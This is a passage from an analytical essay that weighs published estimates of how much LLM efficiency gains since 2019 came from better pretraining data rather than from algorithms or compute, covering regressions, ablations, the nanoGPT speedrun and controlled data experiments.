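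| Scher (2025), catch-up only | Benchmark index | 16x to 60x measured, 20x expected | 2x to 200x (80%, for the expected rate) |
| Anson Ho's own estimate (2026) | Judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

The interval in the first row is wider than the one in the original paper because Ho's essay uses a later calculation with updated data. His own estimate, which he suggests is rough, covers post-training as well as pretraining.

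Ho is somewhat reassured that different methods all suggest a fall of several times a year. Other evidence supports this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, which implies a fall of 2x to 5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an analysis of falling prices for AI services that estimated about 3x. But the estimates in the table share a good deal of material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated studies would be. Two rely on the Llama 3.1 family, and Scher uses Epoch AI's figures for training compute.

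The case that data explains most progress is much stronger if the true rate is near 10x a year than if it is near 3x. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year implies a gain of about a million-fold. Their architectures don't look different enough to explain that, so he concludes that most of it probably came from better data, with some help from algorithms whose benefit grows with scale. At 3x a year, the gain over six years is only about 730-fold, which leaves much less for data to explain.

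### Dividing the credit among developers

Mertens and colleagues drop the assumption that all developers are equally efficient. Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation to 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The score is the share of MMLU-Pro questions that a model gets right, corrected for guessing. Its log-odds are ln(score/(1 − score)), so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes about 1. The period term, which captures progress shared by the whole field, is about 0.7 higher in the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) than in the first (October 2022 to September 2023).

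Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. The shared progress raised them by 0.7, so it was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.7/0.79), or roughly 7.7. The unrounded coefficients give the published figure of 7.5x. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is around 3.5x a year.

This result is less solid than it looks. The period term was already 0.70 in the middle period, so taken literally, shared progress stopped after the first half of 2024. The same conversion also gives very different estimates of shared progress for different groups of models. For the 122 models from major developers, it gives about 2.2x, and the underlying coefficient is not clearly different from zero. When that group is split in half by compute, it gives about 1.7x for the smaller models and 51x for the larger ones.

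Microsoft's developer term is worth about 60x compared with small developers, while DeepSeek's is worth only 2.3x. Data may well explain much of Microsoft's advantage, since its Phi models are a standard example of training on synthetic text. But the term also covers everything else Microsoft does differently, including how closely its training material resembles the test.

More of the effect of data is in the remainder. Most of the 809 entries are fine-tuned versions of other models, and 211 base models account for 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the sample. Where a version has no token count of its own, Mertens and colleagues give it the count of its base model. Two versions of one model can therefore be assigned the same compute but score differently because one had better fine-tuning data, and the equation puts that difference in the remainder. The remainder is large.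 Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th, even after allowing for developer and period.

### How much of the frontier is compute?

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This result comes from comparing Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. In the study's equation, compute accounts for +2.9, shared progress for +0.7, and the change of developer for +0.3. A further term of −1.3 reflects that GPT-4.5 did worse than its size would predict. The terms don't sum exactly to 2.5 because of rounding.

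These results depend on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. They take their figures for large proprietary models from LifeArchitect, a website that publishes estimates for models whose developers disclose little, and they acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. A reader commenting on Scher's post gives another informal estimate of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 20 times lower. If the coefficients stay the same, the lower figure reduces the contribution of compute from +2.9 to about +1.9 and GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency from −1.3 to about −0.3. Compute would then explain about three quarters of the rise instead of more than all of it.

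When Mertens and colleagues removed the models with LifeArchitect estimates, compute was still the main cause of improvement at the frontier. So compute's rank as the main cause seems more reliable than the percentage attributed to it. But compute's share includes the benefit of any extra training text, which counts as scaling.

### What these regressions imply about data

None of these studies measures the quality of each model's training data. They count gains from better data as a yearly trend, a better recipe, an advantage of one developer, an unexplained difference between two models, or even an effect of compute, so none of them can show how much progress came from better data.

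Estimates of total software progress set a rough upper limit on data's contribution, since data can't have contributed more than the total on the same measure unless architectures and training methods got worse. But plausible rates for the total range from 2x to 50x a year, so this limit rules out very little.

The difference between the estimate based on perplexity, about 3x a year, and the higher ones based on benchmarks can't simply be attributed to data. Perplexity does tend to miss improvements in data, but the benchmark studies also cover later years, include some post-training, and give credit for tuning to the tests. The intervals also overlap so much that there may be no difference. Estimates that leave out distilled models don't show how much progress comes from data either, because they still include gains from ordinary filtering and mixing of web text. Ho notes that some of these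 estimates are still very high, which makes him doubt that synthetic data and distillation can account for everything.

Adding a column for data quality would help, but developers of leading models rarely describe their data well enough to fill it in. Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed how much compute developers used without changing their methods, or running experiments in which researchers set the compute or the algorithm. Experiments can isolate the effect of data in the same way, by changing the training text and keeping everything else fixed.

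## How much is left for data once known algorithmic changes are counted?

Another approach is to list the known algorithmic changes, measure how much compute each one saves, and combine the savings. Any part of the overall saving that these changes don't explain might come from better data. Gundlach and colleagues tried this for the 22,000x saving that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from past models. The current version of their paper accounts for 3,360x, which leaves a gap of about 6.5x, but this gap is much weaker evidence about data than it seems.

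### Changes measured one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They then ran ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, an easy target that every version could meet.

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
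| Rescaling signals before each layer's main operations instead of after | 1.87x |
| AdamW as the optimizer instead of the older SGD | 1.67x |
| A newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44x |
| A newer activation function, a simple operation inside each layer | 1.17x |
| A different schedule for the size of training steps | Under 1.05x |

Multiplying such results exaggerates the total. When the team reverted four components at once to approximate a 2017 transformer, multiplying the separate results gave a predicted efficiency loss of 3.55x, but the measured loss was 1.33x. They compare putting one old component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. The 1.33x figure is uncertain, since another analysis of the same runs gives 2.7x.

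The switch from LSTMs to transformers brings the measured total to 7.9x at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other papers that the changes they didn't test multiply that by less than 10. Small models therefore gained less than 100x in all, far short of 22,000x.

### Gains that grow with compute

The team next trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. They fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

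L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the paper's estimate of the loss that no model can remove. A is 74.9 and α is 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer, while A is 39.7 and α is 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the transformer has the larger exponent, its advantage grows with compute, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase. With these constants, an LSTM needs about 29 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP, and about 1,300 times as much to match one trained with 10²² FLOP, which is roughly the level that the paper's totals for 2023 imply.

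Developers did not get all of that 1,300x as soon as they adopted transformers, because they probably divided their compute badly between parameters and tokens. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. The Chinchilla researchers found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both recommendations, and for a run of 10²² FLOP they work out as follows:

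| Recommendation | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 41 billion | 40 billion | 2.23 |
| Chinchilla | 5 billion | 320 billion | 2.14 |

With the Chinchilla split, a run of about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP would reach a loss of 2.23, so the correction reduces the compute needed by about 3.4x at this scale and about 7x at 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues use 3.7x for 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculated 2x to 4x for leading models. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice, which the paper can't confirm for many models.

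The correction counts as a better training method, but in this example it needs eight times as much text. A developer with only 40 billion tokens could not have made full use of it without repeating text, so part of this algorithmic gain depended on larger datasets.

The 2023 total is the product of 352x for moving from LSTMs to transformers trained Kaplan's way, 3.7x for the Chinchilla correction, and about 2.6x for everything else. Most of the 2.6x comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Their contribution is a 2x estimate taken from other papers. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a log scale.

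Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this result to question the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues reported. Suppose developers switch to transformers in 2018, then change only the size of their models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at the 2025 scale, a comparison with LSTMs will show a further tenfold gain even though nobody invented anything. Byrnes thinks the reported rate is mostly an artefact of this kind. A commenter replied that the sample includes models of different sizes from the same years, which should in principle let the regression separate the effects of time and compute, but conceded that time and compute are so strongly correlated in the sample that the results are very noisy.

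### Why the gap doesn't measure data

The missing 6.5x is about 19% of 22,000x on the log scale, but it is not a reliable estimate of data's share. The first version of the paper accounted for 6,930x, which left a gap of only 3.2x, or 12%. The 6,930x figure still appears in the abstract Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026. The gap doubled because the algorithmic estimates changed, without any new evidence about data.

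Gundlach and colleagues did not test any datasets themselves. They take savings of at most 3x for data and 1.68x for tokenizers from other papers, but leave both out of their total because they consider the figures too uncertain. Including both at full value would shrink the gap between their total and the 22,000x estimate to 1.3x, though such a close match would be partly luck because the 22,000x is itself so uncertain.

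Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time implies a total of between about 190x and 17 million x over nine years. They extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues treat the result as covering 2012 to 2023. At the 2.83x a year Gundlach and colleagues quote, the total over eleven years would be about 93,000x and the gap would be 28x.

Whitfill's objection could remove the gap. Gundlach and colleagues describe it as cutting estimated progress by about an order of magnitude, but his factor of nine applies to the yearly rate, so it divides the exponent of the total by nine. Taken literally, it reduces 22,000x to 22,000^(1/9), or about 3x, which is less than the gain from switching to transformers alone.

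The 3,360x estimate is no more certain. The largest training runs in the study used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (by C ≈ 6ND), so reaching 10²² FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. In the paper's sensitivity test, the curves are held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the difference between the two exponents is varied by 25%. A smaller difference reduces the total to 485x, which would leave a gap of 45x. A larger one raises it to 35,860x, and known algorithms would then explain more than the whole target. The exponent for LSTMs is especially doubtful because few people have tried to train them well at large scale. Turning off dropout, a common safeguard against memorising the training text, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

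Even if the two totals matched exactly, that wouldn't show that data contributed little, because both are based on loss, which misses much of the benefit of better data. In the discussion of Beren Millidge's essay, one reader noted that a naive reading of the paper's first version would limit data's contribution to about 3x over eleven years, but doubted that a total based on loss could show this. The coauthor who said there that the paper doesn't support Millidge's claim also gave a personal view that the results suggest many specific changes have produced many specific improvements, which are hard to add up in the same units.

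### A guess that includes data

Byrnes tried a comparison in which data could count. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, recently built nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By Karpathy's account, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. Nanochat costs $73, for three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down like this:

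| Source of saving | Factor | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8x | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 25% |
| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5x | 14% |

If we leave out hardware, data accounts for 45% of the remaining hundredfold gain and is the largest cause. But only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. The other three are guesses that have to multiply to about 100, so lowering one means raising another. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and did not check the breakdown in detail. He gives data a large role because GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered collection of educational pages. Training on such pages would plausibly help a lot on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

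Commenters thought Byrnes had the other factors wrong. His earlier draft allowed up to 20x for fitting software to chips. One commenter replied that large training runs between 2019 and 2025 all used between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, a range of less than 2x, and Byrnes rewrote that part. The same commenter listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimizer, estimated at about 2x. One of the paper's authors answered that those techniques fall outside the period it covers, which ends in 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate of all improvements to learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, from 3x–5x to about 10x.

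The commenter's best example was Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. It reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. The commenter saw this as a tenfold gain without distillation, synthetic data or text chosen to resemble the test. Byrnes answered that DeepMind's training data had about 20 times as much book text as The Pile, which the other two used, and far more news. He also accepted that DeepMind might have had better methods. Since the models differ in both data and methods, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from each.

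### Amodei's compute multipliers

Outsiders can't see most of the improvements that leading companies make, so an estimate from the head of one of those companies provides some evidence. In the 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, often about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and occasionally about 10x. He cites his team's published 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year and guesses that the rate is now about 4x a year.

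Byrnes reads this as implying at least 3,000x over seven years, which he finds far too high for algorithms alone. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of coordinating them cuts utilization from 60% to 40% of their maximum speed. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Amodei might call that a 1.5x multiplier, but anyone who also counts the added chips as growth in compute has already included that gain. The same double counting can happen when engineers adapt training to a new chip that works with less precise numbers.

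One commenter objected that Amodei was giving the current rate and that past rates could have been much lower. Byrnes partly accepted this but would be surprised if progress had sped up much, since the easiest improvements presumably came first. Another commenter had always assumed that compute multipliers include better data. Amodei's examples are changes to the architecture and ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware, and Byrnes doubts that he meant data. Gains from data could make up much of the 4x if it includes them, but they come on top of it if it doesn't. The passage doesn't make clear which he meant, so the 4x can't be used to estimate data's share.

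### A contest with fixed data

Better data can't explain the speedups in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which everyone uses the same dataset. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a small GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The first run took 45 minutes. *Aster* (2026), a paper about an AI system for automated research, reports a record of 95.2 seconds, about 28 times faster.

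*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the change behind each of the first ten records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8. Grouped by type, they multiply to 5.8x:

| Type of change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 2.1x |
| Tuned learning rate and newer position encoding | 1.4x |
| Muon optimizer and its refinements | 1.4x |
| Parallel work, newer software and a more compact number format | 1.3x |

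In the speedrun, many small changes that Gundlach and colleagues never tested add up to a large gain with no change in the data, so an accounting based on a short list of algorithms can miss a lot. Some of those changes, including Muon, came after 2023 and so can't explain the 6.5x gap in their account. But earlier changes that nobody has measured could explain it just as well as better data could.

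In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates from the speedrun that algorithms improved by about 1.6x a year with data and model size fixed. The contest is only about two years old, but he treats its starting point as typical of GPT-2's methods in 2019 and so spreads the total gain of about 30x over seven years. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations rather than running them faster. The rate for large models could be lower, because entrants may have found tricks that work only for this model size and target, or higher, because the contest can't show gains that appear only at scale.

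Gundlach then considers the gain from better data. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while the original used perhaps 100 billion. That suggests a further gain of about 10x, and a combined rate of about 2.2x a year. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, which wastes compute, and FineWeb-Edu may happen to suit HellaSwag. Gundlach suspects that better quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, gave a gain of 2x to 4x.

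## What happens when the same model is trained on older and newer datasets?

In September 2026, Patel and Han published a version of an experiment Beren Millidge had proposed a year earlier. They trained small models with old and new recipes on old and new text, then compared them on benchmarks. From 2019 to 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. These results support Millidge's claim, but they don't fit well with the gain the same experiment found from changing both at once.

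### Seven recipes and seven corpora

For each year, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text, or corpus. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The recipes range from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its code and data. The corpora range from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb.

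They used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, each about 3.2 times the last. At each budget they trained models of different sizes, with fewer training tokens for larger models, and looked for the size with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, so newer tokenizers and longer contexts can't account for any of the gains.

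These runs are small: at the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, with 9 billion tokens, has enough text for that. If the best models were anywhere near that ratio, the data gains come from the kind of text in each corpus rather than the amount.

A badly chosen learning rate can make a good recipe look poor. Patel and Han tried a range of learning rates at five combinations of model size and training length, fitted a formula to the best ones, and used it to set the rates for the other runs. For OLMo 2, they used the rates its developers had published for small models. They did not tune other settings, such as how many tokens the model processes between adjustments. They say the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars show.

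The score is an average over ten fairly easy benchmarks, using a standard test suite called OLMES. To get a multiplier, Patel and Han took the reference's score at a given compute budget and found the least compute with which the newer recipe or corpus reaches the same score.

### The gains don't multiply

| What changes from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years | Range over six years |
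|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x | 2.8x to 4.6x |
| Corpus | 1.51x | 12.0x | 9.3x to 15x |
| Both | 1.57x | About 15x | 11x to 20x |

The ranges extend one standard deviation either side of the estimate, and come from compounding Patel and Han's yearly ranges over six years.

If the two gains were independent, adopting both would save about 44x (12.0 × 3.7). The measured saving is about 15x, barely more than the new corpus gives alone. Even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26x, which is above the top of the range for both together. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though ranges of one standard deviation are not a strict test.

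Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. Their evidence is a grid of 49 models, one for each pairing of a recipe with a corpus, all trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They fitted this formula to the scores:

score = average + recipe effect + corpus effect

It explains 88% of the variance. The other 12% contains noise as well as any interaction between recipes and corpora.

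But an 88% fit doesn't rule out a large overlap between the gains in the comparison that matters here. The joint gain compares just two of the 49 pairings, the oldest recipe on the oldest corpus and the newest on the newest. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 5 points to the score. A 44x gain would then be worth 8.2 points and a 15x gain 5.9, so the newest pairing would score 2.3 points lower than it would if the gains were independent. One shortfall of that size among 49 models might not reduce the overall fit much. Patel and Han also trained each model in the grid only once, so they can't easily distinguish a small interaction from chance. The curves behind the multipliers are better supported, with at least three runs for each point.

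### Data's share depends on the order

Taking the joint gain as 15x, we can divide the credit in either order, or average the two orders with the Shapley method.

| Way of counting | Data | Model recipe | Data's share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0x | 1.25x | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.1x | 3.7x | 52% |
| Shapley average | 7.0x | 2.2x | 72% |

Data accounts for more of the gain than the recipe in every row, but only slightly more in the row where the recipe comes first. If the true recipe gain is at the top of its range and the joint gain is at the bottom, data's share in that row falls to 36%.

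Patel and Han don't specify in their written account which recipe they used to compare corpora, or which corpus they used to compare recipes. The table is based on the assumption that they used the 2019 ones, GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText. If they used the newest recipe and corpus instead, the labels on the first two rows should be swapped, but the average stays the same.

Patel and Han may have used a third arrangement. They mention that NeoX, another of the seven recipes, had a lower loss than GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu, which suggests that they compared recipes on that newer corpus. If they compared corpora with GPT-2's recipe, overlap can't explain the missing gain. Switching to the new text with the old recipe, and then to the new recipe on the new text, is the joint change in two steps, so the two gains should multiply to roughly the joint gain.

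In that case, the recipe gain would have to depend on the amount of compute at which one measures it. With GPT-2's recipe, a model trained on the new text needs only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match what the 2019 baseline does with 10¹⁹. If the joint gain is 15x, OLMo 2's recipe saves a further 1.25x at that point, whereas the reported 3.7x applies at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The new recipe's advantage would have to triple while compute rises twelvefold. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew more slowly than that in the runs by Gundlach and colleagues, so this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The choice of fixed recipe and corpus could change data's share by tens of percentage points, so it would be good to have that choice stated explicitly.

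### What the model gain leaves out

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much model research aims to fix these problems. Most of them don't appear in small runs. If GPT-2's recipe fails at the scale of a modern training run, no amount of extra compute would let it catch up, so the compute multiplier has no finite value.

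The newest recipe, OLMo 2, is a dense model, so the 3.7x model gain leaves out mixture-of-experts designs, which Gundlach and colleagues credited with a further 2x by 2023. If that 2x also applied in this experiment, the model gain would be 7.4x.

Byrnes's guess about model-side progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* works out to about 30% a year, not far above Patel and Han's 24%. Gundlach's estimate from the nanoGPT speedrun is much higher, at about 1.6x a year, which would compound to 17x over the same six years. If models contributed 17x and data 12x, and the gains were independent, data would account for a little under half of the total on a log scale. However, the speedrun measures loss, and its entrants could adopt tricks that no established open model had yet used.

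Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57x a year is also only about half of the 3x that Ho and colleagues estimated from past models. Over six years, the two rates compound to 15x and about 730x. Patel and Han give several possible reasons for the gap, including improvements that help only in larger runs or at longer contexts, the omission of better tokenizers, and the different measure of skill. If 3x is right, their experiment reproduces about 41% of the gain on a log scale, and its split between data and models may not hold for the rest.

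### What the data gain measures

Two results look odd. NeoX beats GPT-2 at the four smaller budgets but loses to it at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and The Pile, a later and much larger corpus, does worse than OpenWebText. Neither reaches the reference score within the tested budgets, so Patel and Han had to extrapolate their multipliers. They suspect that the NeoX result is noise, and NeoX still has the lower loss. They expect The Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, where OpenWebText would run out of fresh pages. Neither result affects the comparison of 2019 with 2025, but both show how much a yearly ranking can depend on the test and the budget.

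The test probably favours data improvements over model improvements. People who build corpora now choose their filters by training models and comparing benchmark scores, often on tests much like the ones in OLMES, whereas many changes to architecture and optimizers were adopted because they lowered loss. A commenter on the essay thought Patel and Han should have used generative perplexity instead, which uses a separate model to score how probable each trained model's output is. Models trained on different corpora would then be scored by the same model. But this method has its own bias, because it favours text that the scoring model can easily predict, including dull or repetitive text.

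*What Carries Forward? (2026)*, a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, cites controlled experiments from 2024 in which the age, composition and filtering of the training data all affected performance. A 2019 corpus contains nothing about later events, so a model trained on a newer corpus may do better on some questions merely because the data is newer. This effect should be small on tests of common sense and school science, and larger on topical questions.

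The experiment also covers a narrow range of data. Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the benchmarks are in English. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text or material written by experts. Patel had earlier made a broader claim, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, that data is the real driver of progress. He argued that laggards catch up within months because they can copy data through a leader's public service but can't copy its training tricks. His main examples were expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning, so an experiment with filtered web pages can't test that argument. Fast catch-up also has other explanations, such as published research and staff who change employers.

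### Many datasets with one recipe

In an earlier project, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a public contest in which entrants select training text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered web pages. Everyone then trains the same standard transformer with the same settings, so only the data varies. The runs come in five sizes, from 412 million parameters and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to 6.9 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Even the smallest uses twice as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. The main score averages 22 tasks on a scale where 0 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect.

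The team first compared four existing corpora by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens. The last row gives results for the team's own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, under the same settings.

| Corpus | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 41.0 |

The older corpora score within 2.7 points of one another. RefinedWeb scored highest of them, although it contains only web pages and Dolma and RedPajama add sources that people usually consider better, such as Wikipedia. Li and colleagues found that part of the reason was how the makers extracted text from web pages. In smaller runs, replacing Common Crawl's ready-made text, which keeps menus and copyright notices, with a stricter extraction raised the score from 20.7 to at least 24.1.

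DCLM-Baseline's main advantage comes from a simple classifier that scores every page, with only the top 10% kept. The team trained it with 200,000 positive examples, half of them synthetic instructions with answers and half from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Other definitions of good text worked much worse. With no classifier, the score was 38.3. A classifier trained to prefer pages like Wikipedia lowered it to 35.7, and one trained on pages linked from Reddit lowered it to 34.7.

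This success suggests that the data improved partly by coming to resemble the tests, which also consist largely of questions and answers. To check whether copied test questions explained the gains, Li and colleagues removed passages that matched questions and answer options from two benchmarks and retrained the model. The scores did not fall, and accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, went from 51.8% to 52.7%. Copied questions are therefore unlikely to explain the gains on those two tests, but text in a similar style may still have helped.

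### From points to compute

To compare these results with Patel and Han's 12x, we need to convert points into compute. Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on two amounts of text from DCLM-Baseline and from FineWeb-Edu, using a better learning rate than in the runs in the table above.

| Corpus | Score with 140 billion tokens | Score with 280 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
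| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 | 41.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 | 48.9 |

DCLM-Baseline scores higher with half the tokens than FineWeb-Edu does with the full number, so its multiplier over FineWeb-Edu is more than 2x on this measure. In these rows, doubling the training compute adds 3.2 to 4.8 points. At those rates, DCLM-Baseline's 6.8-point lead over C4 is equivalent to very roughly 2.7x to 4.4x the training compute. This is well below 12x, though the reference corpus, tests and scale all differ.

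Comparing DCLM-Baseline's score in this table (44.1) with C4's score in the previous one (34.2) would overstate the effect of the data. The models are the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens, but 3.1 points of the 9.9-point difference come from the better learning rate.

Li and colleagues advertise a larger multiplier, 6.6x. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly DCLM-Baseline with some added code and mathematics. It averaged 45.4 on the full set of 53 tasks, close to the 46.3 of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. The comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in their training recipes as well as their data. Meta also trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, much further past the compute-optimal amount for its size. By the Chinchilla formula, a developer who split compute optimally between parameters and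 tokens could have achieved Llama 3's advantage in loss with about 4x the compute instead of 6.6x. Better data and all the other differences between the two models therefore account for about 4x.

DataComp-LM makes a similar claim about Llama 2 7B. A model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, with a seventh of the compute, scored 50.8% on MMLU, against 45.8% for Llama 2. But it averaged 31.8 across all 53 tasks, against 34.1 for Llama 2. The reduction in compute needed to match Llama 2 is therefore more than 7x on MMLU but less than 7x on the full set of tasks.

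Even the scoring method for a single test can change the result. One method compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D, and another compares the probabilities it gives to the full text of each answer. Li and colleagues found that DCLM-Baseline led FineWeb-Edu by close to 10 points on MMLU with the first method, but the two were about level with the second. They prefer the first for larger models because the second gives strong models similar scores. Still, we should be cautious about exact multipliers when a data gain nearly disappears under another reasonable scoring method.

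Researchers who study architecture have also found large effects from data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs that trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The average score over ten tasks was 60.1 with Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC-HQ, 57.0 with DCLM-Baseline and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. This 7-point spread is larger than the gain on the same average from Canon layers, the architectural change the paper tests, so its experiments keep the data fixed. Because all three corpora are recent, a comparison that uses one corpus per year, like Patel and Han's, could give a noticeably different rate if it used a different one for the final year.

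### When data and training settings reinforce each other

The gains from data and recipes seem to overlap in Patel and Han's experiment, but *DataComp-LM* reports a case of the opposite. Li and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without the classifier filter, at two learning rates, and tested them on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

| | No classifier filter | Classifier filter |
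|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 25.4% | 29.2% |
| Higher learning rate | 25.5% | 38.3% |

On MMLU, the better learning rate alone did almost nothing and the filter alone added 3.8 points, but together they added 12.9. Data therefore gets 29% of the credit if we count the filter first and 99% if we count it last. Part of the reason is that MMLU scores barely change when a model improves but is still close to guessing. On the 22-task average, which starts rising earlier, the filter added 2.7 points at the low learning rate and 4.4 at the higher one. The filter helped more at the higher learning rate on both tests, although Li and colleagues describe the two improvements as independent.

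Changing the training setup affects the size of the gaps between datasets more than their ranking. In runs with 1.4 billion parameters, DCLM-Baseline beat RedPajama and RedPajama beat C4 at all five combinations of settings the team tried, but DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 ranged from 4.2 to 6.5 points. The order also stayed much the same when the team switched to a slightly different transformer, and even to Mamba, a quite different architecture. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a better dataset will still be better with next year's model, without knowing how much compute it will save.

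## Why do reported gains from better data differ so much?

Published multipliers for better pretraining data range from under 2x to more than 10x. Patel and Han's 12.0x covers six years of change in public text, while developers of individual datasets report gains of 1.8x to 7.7x. These numbers could all be right, because a multiplier depends on the baseline, the tests, the amount of compute, and how long the model trains relative to its size.

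### The choice of baseline

In August 2025 DatologyAI, a company that curates training data for other developers, announced BeyondWeb, a synthetic dataset of web pages that a language model has rewritten, for example as questions and answers or in a more instructive style. For *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI Team, 2025), the company trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens from several datasets and compared their average scores on 14 benchmarks.

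| Training text | Score after 180 billion tokens | BeyondWeb tokens needed to match it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 56.6 | 23.2 billion | 7.7x |
| Nemotron-Synth | 61.1 | 66.2 billion | 2.7x |
| BeyondWeb | 63.7 | | |

Both multipliers describe BeyondWeb, but the 7.7x compares it with RedPajama and the 2.7x compares it with Nemotron-Synth. RedPajama is a public collection with very little curation, and DatologyAI chose it to make the effect of synthetic text easy to see. Nemotron-Synth leaves less room for improvement because it consists of good web pages that Nvidia had already rewritten with a language model. By 2025 developers had better public text than RedPajama, such as DCLM-Baseline, which had scored 5.7 points higher in the DataComp-LM tests. The 7.7x therefore includes gains that other people had already made, and the 2.7x is a better guide to what BeyondWeb added.

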